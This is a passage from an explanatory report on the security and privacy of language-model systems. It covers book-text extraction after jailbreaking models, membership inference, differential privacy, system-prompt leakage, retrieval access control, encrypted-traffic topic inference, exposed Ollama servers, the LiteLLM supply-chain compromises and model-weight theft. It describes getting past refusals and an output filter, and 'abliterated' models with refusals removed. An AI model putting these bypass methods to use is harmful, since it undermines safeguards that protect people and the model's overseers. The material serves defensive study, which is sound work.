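The researchers had to jailbreak Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to start extracting text, but not the other two models. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue past the first chapter. It may still have memorized the rest, and a separate attempt might get further. The settings also differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them.

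*Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments still recovered no more than 10 percent of the text. They told the four companies about the method in September 2025 and found 90 days later that it still worked on some of their systems. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

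Researchers disagree about how much more data leaks after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse requests. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study, reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid because the study counted matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the excerpt, which could give away some of its wording, and the study had no control using books the models hadn't seen.

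The objection is convincing for the headline figure, because with roughly a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains, many five-word matches would occur by chance. But Cooper accepts that the same study extracted some unbroken passages of hundreds of words, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of memorised text. Cooper also co-wrote most of the other extraction studies described here, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

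Books suit these experiments because researchers can check the output against a known text. But results from books may overstate the risk to private records, since a popular novel appears in many places online and a discharge letter might appear once or not at all. A chatbot that recites a published novel may infringe copyright, but this is a content risk because it reveals no secret. If the chatbot recites a patient's letter by the same mechanism, it breaches the patient's confidentiality.

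Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate text from the training data. Software compares passages and keeps one copy of each, treating passages that differ only in formatting or a few words as duplicates. The phone number results suggest this should help most with text that appears many times. It helps less with an unusual passage that appears only once, which the model may still memorise.

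Redaction deals with some of those cases by deleting names, phone numbers and other identifying details, or replacing them with placeholders. It works best on details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, but may miss a sentence saying that a small town's only dentist had a kidney transplant last March.

Once a model is in use, its provider can limit the number of queries and block output that matches protected text. A limit of 100 queries would keep the chance of extracting the passage in the earlier example below 10 percent, although an attacker could get around it by using several accounts. Output filters can also fail to prevent extraction. Ahmed and colleagues encountered Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted material but still extracted most of a book. Neither measure protects a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run it without the provider's controls.

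### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference has a narrower goal than extraction, which is to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it, and looks for signs that the model was trained on it. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on letters from its HIV clinic, anyone who could show that a man's letter was in the training data would learn something about his health.

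The simplest attacks check how well the model predicts the record, since models tend to predict their training data better than other text. But some text is easy to predict even for models that weren't trained on it, so stronger attacks use reference models. The attacker trains these on different samples of similar data, some including the record and some not, then checks which group the target model resembles more.

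Average accuracy is a poor way to score these attacks. Suppose half the records in a test are members, and one attack is right 51 percent of the time on every kind of record. Another identifies 4 percent of the members with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. Both are 51 percent accurate, but only the second puts anyone in real danger. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) propose counting how many members an attack finds while wrongly accusing very few non-members, such as no more than 0.1 percent. They found that most earlier attacks performed poorly by this standard, and that their own attack, LiRA, was ten times more powerful.

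The low limit on false accusations matters even more in practice, where members are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a city's million residents are in the clinic's data. An attack that finds all of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce 9,990 false accusations, and only about one in eleven people flagged would be a patient.

LiRA needs many reference models, so running it against a large language model takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to test whether it would work. The largest had about a billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

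Under typical training conditions, where a model goes through its data once, LiRA beat chance, with AUCs from 0.547 to 0.699 and no steady trend by model size. Repetition made the attack stronger. Over ten passes through the same data, its AUC against one model rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the records most exposed to membership inference were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But even the easiest of these to extract had only about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing per try, so an attacker would need about 230,000 tries for a 90 percent chance of seeing it. A company that tests only for extraction could therefore miss a membership leak.

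Some earlier studies had reported more success, with AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them used text from before a model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. An attack could do well just by recognising the newer text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) avoids this by using versions of a model saved partway through training. Its members are texts the model has already processed, and its non-members are texts from the same collection that the model has not yet reached.

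The risk is probably higher when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, because the dataset is smaller and the model often trains on it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces an attack on fine-tuned models that doesn't require the attacker to train any model and needs only two model runs per query. It outperformed earlier attacks in most of the settings tested, which suggests that audits using older attacks may have underestimated the leakage. The weak results on general training data are little reassurance for a hospital that fine-tunes its assistant on patient letters.

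### Differential privacy

Removing duplicates and names makes leaks less likely, but neither measure puts a limit on them. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

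Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Including one person's record can't make any outcome much more likely than it would be without that record. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and an ε of zero would mean the record had no effect. The δ (delta) term is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, is the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy, according to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome with a 1 percent chance without a given record has at most about a 7.4 percent chance with it. Similarly, a membership inference attack that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of non-members can correctly identify at most about 0.74 percent of members.

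Google's engineers got this guarantee by changing how the model learns. At each step of ordinary training, software calculates how each example would change the weights and applies the average. For VaultGemma, the software first shrank any change above a fixed size, so that no example could have an outsized effect. It then added random noise to hide each example's remaining influence. Noise also hides useful information, so the engineers used very large batches, about 518,000 examples per step, so that patterns common to many examples would outweigh the noise.

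The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. The protection weakens quickly if details about one patient appear in several sequences. With two sequences, the effective ε doubles to 4, and the factor of 7.4 becomes about 55. Sinha and colleagues say that a document could enter the training mix up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Removing duplicates is therefore still useful with differential privacy.

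To check the result, Google's team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It completed none of them exactly or even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model without the protection had memorised a detectable amount. The team took only one answer per prompt, so the test couldn't rule out rare leaks over many tries, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the test.

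Differential privacy made VaultGemma a much weaker model. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
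| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from about five years earlier. Compared with Gemma 3, it lost the most in general knowledge. That makes sense, because a method that limits the influence of each document suppresses facts found in only a few documents much as it suppresses private details. Privacy protection doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe.

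Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model. This protects the fine-tuning records but not data the model memorised earlier. That may be enough for a hospital worried about its own patient letters, provided it doesn't describe the whole model as private.

### Pasted records and stored conversations

A training method can't protect a record that staff paste into a chat window. A doctor who asks a public chatbot to summarise a patient's letter has sent the letter to another company before the model responds. The Johns Hopkins worker's upload was this kind of disclosure. Depending on the contract and settings, the provider may store the letter, let employees read it when they check for abuse, or use it to train a later model. Training could also make the letter part of that model's weights, and deleting the stored conversation would not remove it.

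The hospital has to act before the text leaves its network. It can block unapproved services, but staff who find them useful will look for a way around the block unless they have an approved alternative. It can also use software to redact names, dates of birth and record numbers from prompts. That works for a question about drug interactions in a 60-year-old with kidney disease, since the answer doesn't depend on who the patient is. Redaction works less well for a full case history, because the remaining details may together identify the patient.

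The hospital's own assistant creates a similar store of sensitive text. Deleting conversations sooner reduces what a single leak can expose. If patients have 10,000 conversations a day, the hospital will hold 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year, but 300,000 if it deletes them after 30 days. Engineers need some records to investigate faults, and auditors may need them for longer. The hospital could keep the full text briefly, then keep only the times, errors and document numbers.

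Logs can be misused at any time before their scheduled deletion. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list insiders as a type of attacker because operators may have access to logs, prompts and data stores. They recommend splitting sensitive duties between people, requiring approval for access and recording who looked at what. Outsiders can also read logs left in open storage, as happened at 302.ai.

Users sometimes publish conversations without meaning to. Many chatbots can create a link to a conversation, and often anyone with the link can open the page without logging in. If the link appears on a public website, a search engine may list the page in its results, where strangers can find it by searching for a name or an illness. This can expose a conversation that the user may have meant to show to one relative, even though nobody has bypassed a security control.

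Providers can prevent most of this by requiring a login, making links expire and marking shared pages so that search engines don't index them. They can also warn users in plain words that a link is public. Deleting the page later is less reliable because copies may remain elsewhere.

### Hidden instructions and other people's files

The system prompt is part of the model's input whenever it answers, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider it a minor problem if general guidance leaks, such as an instruction to be brief. A leak is more serious if the prompt contains secrets or details that help someone bypass the system's rules. Instructing the model not to reveal the prompt may stop only casual attempts. If the assistant needs a password to reach an appointment system, other software can store the password and make the connection without showing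 it to the model.

Retrieved files need a different solution, because the model has to see a patient's record to answer questions about it. Retrieval software often turns every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Two patients' blood test reports may have nearly the same embedding. If a patient asks about "my blood test from June", the closest match could easily belong to someone else.

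The search therefore has to apply the access rules from the start. The assistant passes the patient's verified identity to the search software, which searches only the files that this patient may see and ranks them by relevance. Putting the rule in the system prompt instead ("show patients only their own records") would rely on the model to follow it every time, even with another patient's file already in its context. Restricting the search also limits the damage if somebody plants instructions in a document, because the model can't reveal a file it never received.

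Those rules have to cover copies as well as original files. Some assistants save facts from one conversation to use in later ones, and a mistake in how they store these memories could show one patient's details to another. The embeddings need protection too, because they can reveal something about the documents they came from. Permissions also change, so a nurse who moves to another ward should lose access to the old ward's files in the search software as well as in the main records system.

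### Working out the topic from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the text that passes between a user and a chatbot, but anyone watching the network, such as a café Wi-Fi operator, an internet provider or a government, can still see the size and timing of each packet. These details are more revealing with chatbots because they usually send an answer one or a few tokens at a time. Common encryption methods add a fixed amount to the length of each piece, so a longer word makes a larger packet.

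In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns to identify a conversation's topic without decrypting it. They had a language model generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers (programs that sort examples into groups) to tell the two kinds of traffic apart, and tested them on versions of the question held back from training.

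The researchers scored the classifiers on a combination of precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 100 percent. In the detailed results, the best classifier scored above 98 percent for 12 of the models, although McDonald and Bar Or give the number as 17 in their text. Scores ranged from 81.9 to 84.0 percent for Google's Gemini models and from 71.2 to 77.5 percent for Amazon's Nova models.

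Nearly half of the traffic in the experiment was about money laundering, which made the task much easier than real surveillance. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. The observer could find half of them without false alarms for only eight models.

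These projections are fragile. If a classifier found 20 percent of the target conversations but raised one false alarm per 10,000 others, its precision would fall from 100 percent to about 17 percent. A test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions can't measure such a small error rate with much confidence. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution, and they tested only one topic. But a real observer could collect more data and watch the same person over many conversations, both of which would probably make the attack stronger.

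One defence is padding, which adds a random amount of meaningless text to each packet to hide the length of the words. When McDonald and Bar Or tested it on GPT-4o mini, the attack's score fell from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent. McDonald and Bar Or chose this model because the defences worked unusually poorly on it. Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried.

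The remaining scores look high, but McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. A provider can get stronger protection by making every packet the same size and sending packets at a constant rate, but this uses more bandwidth and slows down the answers. Even the fake packets, a milder measure, doubled or tripled the traffic.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had added defences by October, so the published scores apply to their systems before the changes. Some other companies declined to act, and several never replied. A hospital choosing a supplier could ask which defences the supplier uses, since patients cannot tell from the chat window.

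## How are the servers, software and weights behind a model attacked?

Padding protects a conversation only in transit. In January 2025, DeepSeek left a database of users' conversations open to anyone on the internet who found it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just become famous for its R1 model, and researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, checked what outsiders could reach on its network. They found the database within minutes.

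### An open database

The Wiz researchers first listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses. Most led to ordinary pages, such as the chatbot and its documentation. A computer accepts connections on numbered channels called ports, and websites normally use two of them. The researchers then checked other ports and found two that led to ClickHouse, a database program that companies often use for logs, which required no password.

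Wiz used a standard command to list the database's tables. One held more than a million log entries, starting on 6 January, which included chats in plain text, details of internal systems, and API keys, which programs use like passwords to call a service. Wiz went no further, but any outsider could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy files from the server. DeepSeek fixed the flaw promptly after Wiz reported it. It is unclear from Wiz's account whether anyone else had found it first.

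The same search would have worked against an online shop, because it didn't involve the language model. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has a commercial reason to argue that the immediate dangers to AI services come from the infrastructure around the models, but the DeepSeek case supports the claim. The remedies are also old. A company can require a login, keep its databases on a private network and regularly scan its own addresses as an intruder would. Keeping keys out of the logs limits the damage if those measures fail, since a stolen key can open other systems.

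The Chinese security company NSFOCUS reviewed five leaks from early 2025, including DeepSeek's. In another, according to NSFOCUS's *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis*, a seller on a criminal forum offered data on more than 30,000 users of the chatbot service OmniGPT, including over 34 million lines of conversation. The figures come from the seller, and nobody has explained how the intruder got in.

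### Models on private servers

A hospital that doesn't want to trust a supplier with its patients' conversations can run an open model on its own computers. Many people run open models with Ollama, a free program that downloads models and answers requests. Ollama doesn't require a login by default. This does little harm while the program accepts requests only from the same machine, but some users open its port to the internet so they can use the model from elsewhere.

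On 1 March 2025, China's national vulnerability database (CNVD) warned in *Ollama未授权访问漏洞* (2025) that a stranger who reaches such a server could steal the model, feed it false information, use up its computing power or change its settings. Attackers were already doing so by 13 March, according to NSFOCUS's *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)* (2025). These attacks threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. False information fed to a model could do the same harm as a false page planted in the hospital's drug list.

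Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, cite nearly 20,000 found in a search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and 152,137 in a study that added up every address seen over 362 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* counts 175,000 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, but a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. A yearly total includes servers that were open for only one afternoon, so the number exposed at any moment is probably much closer to the lower figures. Some of the servers counted may also be decoys set up by researchers.

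Chinese newspapers reported in March 2025 that nearly 90 percent of servers running privately deployed models lacked proper safeguards. That figure comes from OECD's *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models*, an AI-generated summary that doesn't explain how it was measured.

According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, 48 percent of the hosts in the SentinelOne count could call tools, for example to run code, so an intruder could use them for more than generating text. In March 2026 a centre under China's Ministry of Public Security warned that many owners of OpenClaw, a popular agent program, had made the same mistake of putting their agents directly on the public internet (Zhao, 2026).

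### What visitors did to four decoy servers

Elzer and colleagues set up four decoy servers, known as honeypots, to see what happens to an exposed server. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so every visit is at least a little suspicious. Two of the decoys were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. All four used software to imitate Ollama's replies, with no language model behind it. The software waited nearly a minute before replying when a visitor asked for a model that wasn't loaded. One decoy at each site could also keep track of a visitor's earlier requests, do simple sums and repeat a word when asked.

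From 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Nearly four-fifths were only queries about the server's Ollama version or available models. Of the roughly 56,000 requests that gave a model a task, more than half were arithmetic, such as 7 times 8. Elzer and colleagues think these were mostly checks that the server worked and that the model was what it appeared to be.

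Some visitors went further:

- In 55 requests, they entered a file path in place of a model's name, hoping the server would hand over cloud passwords or private login keys.
- Others put commands into the settings for a new model, to make the server mine cryptocurrency.
- Some created fake models under the names of real ones. A number of these carried instructions to ask users for a bitcoin donation.
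- A few tried to exhaust the server with very long inputs or answers that would never end.

The study is better evidence of what attackers try than of who they are. About 65 percent of the addresses contacted only one decoy, and 8 percent contacted all four. Elzer and colleagues suggest that either a few groups carry out the large scans or the scanners spread their work over many addresses. They traced one campaign, which tried a long series of known flaws, to a Russian internet provider, but an attacker can rent a server in almost any country. Some visitors were legitimate, since companies such as Shodan scan the whole internet. The total number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of attackers, because a single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy.

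Elzer and colleagues had to infer motives from the requests, which suggest that visitors wanted free computing power, stolen passwords and money. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful material, such as a recipe for methamphetamine, but visitors made 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse. The low number of harmful prompts may reflect the decoys' limits more than the visitors' aims. A decoy that could manage only sums and stock replies would not have fooled anyone who asked a harder question, and the visitor might then have left.

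Most of these attempts would fail against a server that requires a login and accepts connections only from the hospital's network. An intruder who gets in anyway can do much less if the server can connect only to a short list of approved addresses, because a mining program has to contact other computers to earn money and a thief has to send stolen passwords somewhere.

### Dangerous model files

An attacker can get code past the hospital's firewall by hiding it in a model file that the hospital installs. For years, many developers shared weights in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Loading the file runs those instructions, so a stranger's model could copy the hospital's passwords before anyone asks it a question. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

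Attackers can exploit mistakes in the program that reads a model file even when the file contains no instructions. Ollama uses a format called GGUF, in which the file lists the position and size of each block of weights. An attacker can list a size that puts the end of a block past the end of the file. If the program doesn't check the size, it keeps reading into whatever else is in the server's memory, which may include other users' prompts or keys. The security firm Cyera found such a flaw and named it "Bleeding Llama". ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) relays the firm's warning that attackers could exploit it without logging in. Two weeks earlier, CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) described a leak of server memory through the code that compresses uploaded models.

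An attacker can also use a malicious file to disrupt availability alone. In older versions of Ollama, a crafted model file made the program divide by zero and crash. The official severity rating in CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-0317* (2025) is "none" for confidentiality and integrity and "high" for availability.

The hospital can reduce these risks by installing updates, refusing uploads from strangers and opening new files on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. It can also check a file's digital signature. A valid signature proves that the file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since, but the file may already have been unsafe when its publisher signed it.

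### The two LiteLLM compromises

An AI application typically depends on dozens of free software packages, and many developers download them from PyPI, the main public library for Python. Attackers sometimes upload fake packages with familiar names. In early 2025, somebody published packages called "deepseek" and "deepseekai" that stole passwords. PyPI's staff removed them the same day, after just over 200 downloads, according to NSFOCUS.

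Tampering with a genuine package reaches far more people. LiteLLM is a popular package that lets an application call models from many companies through one interface, so it often runs on machines that hold valuable keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its code. Attackers had compromised Trivy first and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

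The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In one of the two versions, installing the package was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

LiteLLM said that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because its staff carried out the quarantine and published a timeline. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check whether they had a bad version.

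At its usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have been installed about 258,000 times in that time. The malicious versions therefore made up about 46 percent of installations, which suggests that nearly half of LiteLLM's users automatically took the newest version. The number of victims is less certain, since one company's automated systems may download a package hundreds of times. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed passwords and keys from more than 2,500 organisations.

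LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers broke into it again in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describes how:

1. In May, an employee accidentally published the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. Colleagues removed the file quickly but forgot to cancel the key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. There they found a token, a kind of digital pass, with the project owner's full rights over LiteLLM's code on GitHub.
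3. The attacker used those rights to steal more tokens, including two that belonged to engineers.
4. The attacker tried to redirect the release system to a malicious copy of the package. The change needed approval that they couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

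Publishing normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier in the week, the company had relaxed that rule to release fixes faster, letting any two engineers approve a release. This offers little protection when one attacker holds both engineers' tokens. Wang notes that an attacker with the owner's rights could have removed the device requirement anyway.

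The malicious version stayed on PyPI for just under two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of it, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

Signatures didn't help in October because LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed the malicious version. The company has since stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer one for a thief to copy. This change probably wouldn't have stopped the October attacker, who controlled the signing system.

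PyPI recommends two practices that would have protected most users in both cases. The first is using a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a fingerprint of its contents, so that a new release isn't installed automatically. LiteLLM's official ready-made installation fixed its versions in advance and was not affected by the March attack. The second is setting a "cooldown", which ignores any release younger than a set age, for example three days. This would have helped with LiteLLM because PyPI's staff removed all the malicious versions within hours.

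Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw that let outsiders insert database commands while the program checked their key, and another that in some installations let them reach management functions without logging in. A company that delayed every update by three days would have stayed exposed to both flaws longer. PyPI therefore advises users to let urgent security fixes skip the cooldown.

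### Running up the bill

Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud accounts could use. Criminals who take over such accounts run models at the owner's expense or sell access. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking". NSFOCUS cites research by the security firm Sysdig that put the cost to some victims as high as $100,000 a day.

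Thieves can get some keys without malware because developers leave them in the code of their websites. Researchers at Truffle Security found 11,908 working keys and passwords in 400 terabytes of public web pages collected in December 2024. Keys that expire quickly make accounts safer, and a spending cap limits the loss if someone steals a key.

An attacker can also waste computing power without stealing anything. A language model performs a large calculation for every token it writes, so a short question can use a lot of computation if it produces a long answer. Reasoning models are more vulnerable because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. In early 2025, researchers at Peking University reported that a short, apparently harmless question could make DeepSeek R1 keep reasoning without reaching an answer.

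Suppose an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens and a trick question makes the model write 30,000. A thousand trick questions would need as much output as 60,000 ordinary ones, though they take no more effort to send than a thousand ordinary ones. If the provider stops every answer at 3,000 tokens, the same attack equals only 6,000 ordinary questions. The limit would also cut off answers to some honest users whose problems need long reasoning. Providers can reduce this problem by giving known customers a higher limit and by stopping answers that become repetitive.

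A spending cap limits the hospital's bill, but a denial-of-wallet attack can still stop the service by using up the day's budget. The hospital needs an alarm that goes off well below the cap, and separate limits for each user so that one person can't spend the whole budget.

### Copying the weights

The most valuable thing on a developer's servers is usually the model. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but a thief can copy the finished weights like any other file, then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer can't revoke the copy as it would revoke a stolen access key.

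The size of the weights gives defenders some help because large files take longer to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from those servers to 10 megabits per second, the copy takes 31 hours, which gives the security team much longer to notice. That is still fast enough to send several hundred pages of text every second, so the limit need not slow the model's answers. A patient thief could compress the weights or send them in small pieces, so the limit works best alongside software that flags unusual transfers.

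The research organisation RAND proposed a scale for this kind of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the defences should withstand:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
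| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Their more immediate advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to try to steal them.

Developers have since described their own security targets. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including limits on outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights. The protections were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company, so the goal is nearer to SL3 than SL4. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year used RAND's scale and recommended higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. Setting these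 targets doesn't show that the companies have met them.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder with full control of the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by using chips that encrypt a protected area of memory to stop even the server's administrator from reading it. Before sending the key that decrypts the weights, the owner checks the chip's signed record of the software it is running to confirm that nobody has changed that software. A flaw in the approved software could still leak the weights from inside the protected area.

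Encryption methods also become less secure over time. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switch to post-quantum encryption forward to the first half of 2027. This type of encryption should resist attacks by future quantum computers.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

None of these measures stops a competitor from using a model's normal interface to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to answer in the same way. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Doing it with another company's model, against that company's terms of use, is a form of theft.

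The copy isn't exact, because the questioner sees only the model's answers, not its weights. But it can save a rival much of the work of figuring out how to make a model reason or write code well. In February 2026, Anthropic, citing its own figures, accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

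Distillation is hard to block. These figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account low enough to stop the copying would also stop many paying customers. The provider has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar questions arriving together, and check customers' identities before allowing heavy use. It can also show only a summary of the model's reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training but harder for honest users to check.

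## Why do models produce false or harmful content, and what reduces it?

Unlike theft or sabotage, fabricated output needs no attacker, and an honest question can be enough to produce it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors to how developers train and grade models.

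### Why prediction leads to false statements

A base model has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with what looks like an easier task, judging whether a finished statement is valid. Software can use any base model as a judge by accepting the statements to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off. To test the judge, the researchers imagine a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half picked at random from plausible falsehoods. They proved that:

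error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − *V*/*E* − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test statements the judge gets wrong. For a single question, *V* is the number of valid answers, *E* is the number of plausible wrong ones, and the cut-off is 1/*E*. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities above the cut-off differ from those in the training text.

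Suppose a model has no information about a woman's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge correctly rejects the false dates but also rejects the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misjudgement rate is 50 percent. No date passes the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7 percent.

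The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the errors in real training data should make matters worse. The formula tells us little when a question has few possible wrong answers, because *V*/*E* is then large. It is also useful only when δ is small, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gives a 70 percent chance. Learning to predict text pushes a model towards calibration, but a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. The bound doesn't rule this out, because such a model would predict text poorly and so have a large δ.

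Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions using a table of facts and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would not fabricate. The website Live in the Future misread their work when it cited it to call a finished model's high fabrication rate "structurally inevitable".

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory also gives a minimum error rate. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The model may well have stored those facts, but their share indicates how many facts it never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, if a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are species she has recorded only once, the chance that her next bird is a new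 species is about one in five.

The floor is approximate because the full formula subtracts a term that shrinks as the training data grows. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million examples will have an error rate of at least about 8 percent. With a billion examples, that minimum rises to about 19 percent. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear many times in any large body of text.

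Some errors come from how models process text, not from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. Models process text as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as single letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### Why tests reward guessing

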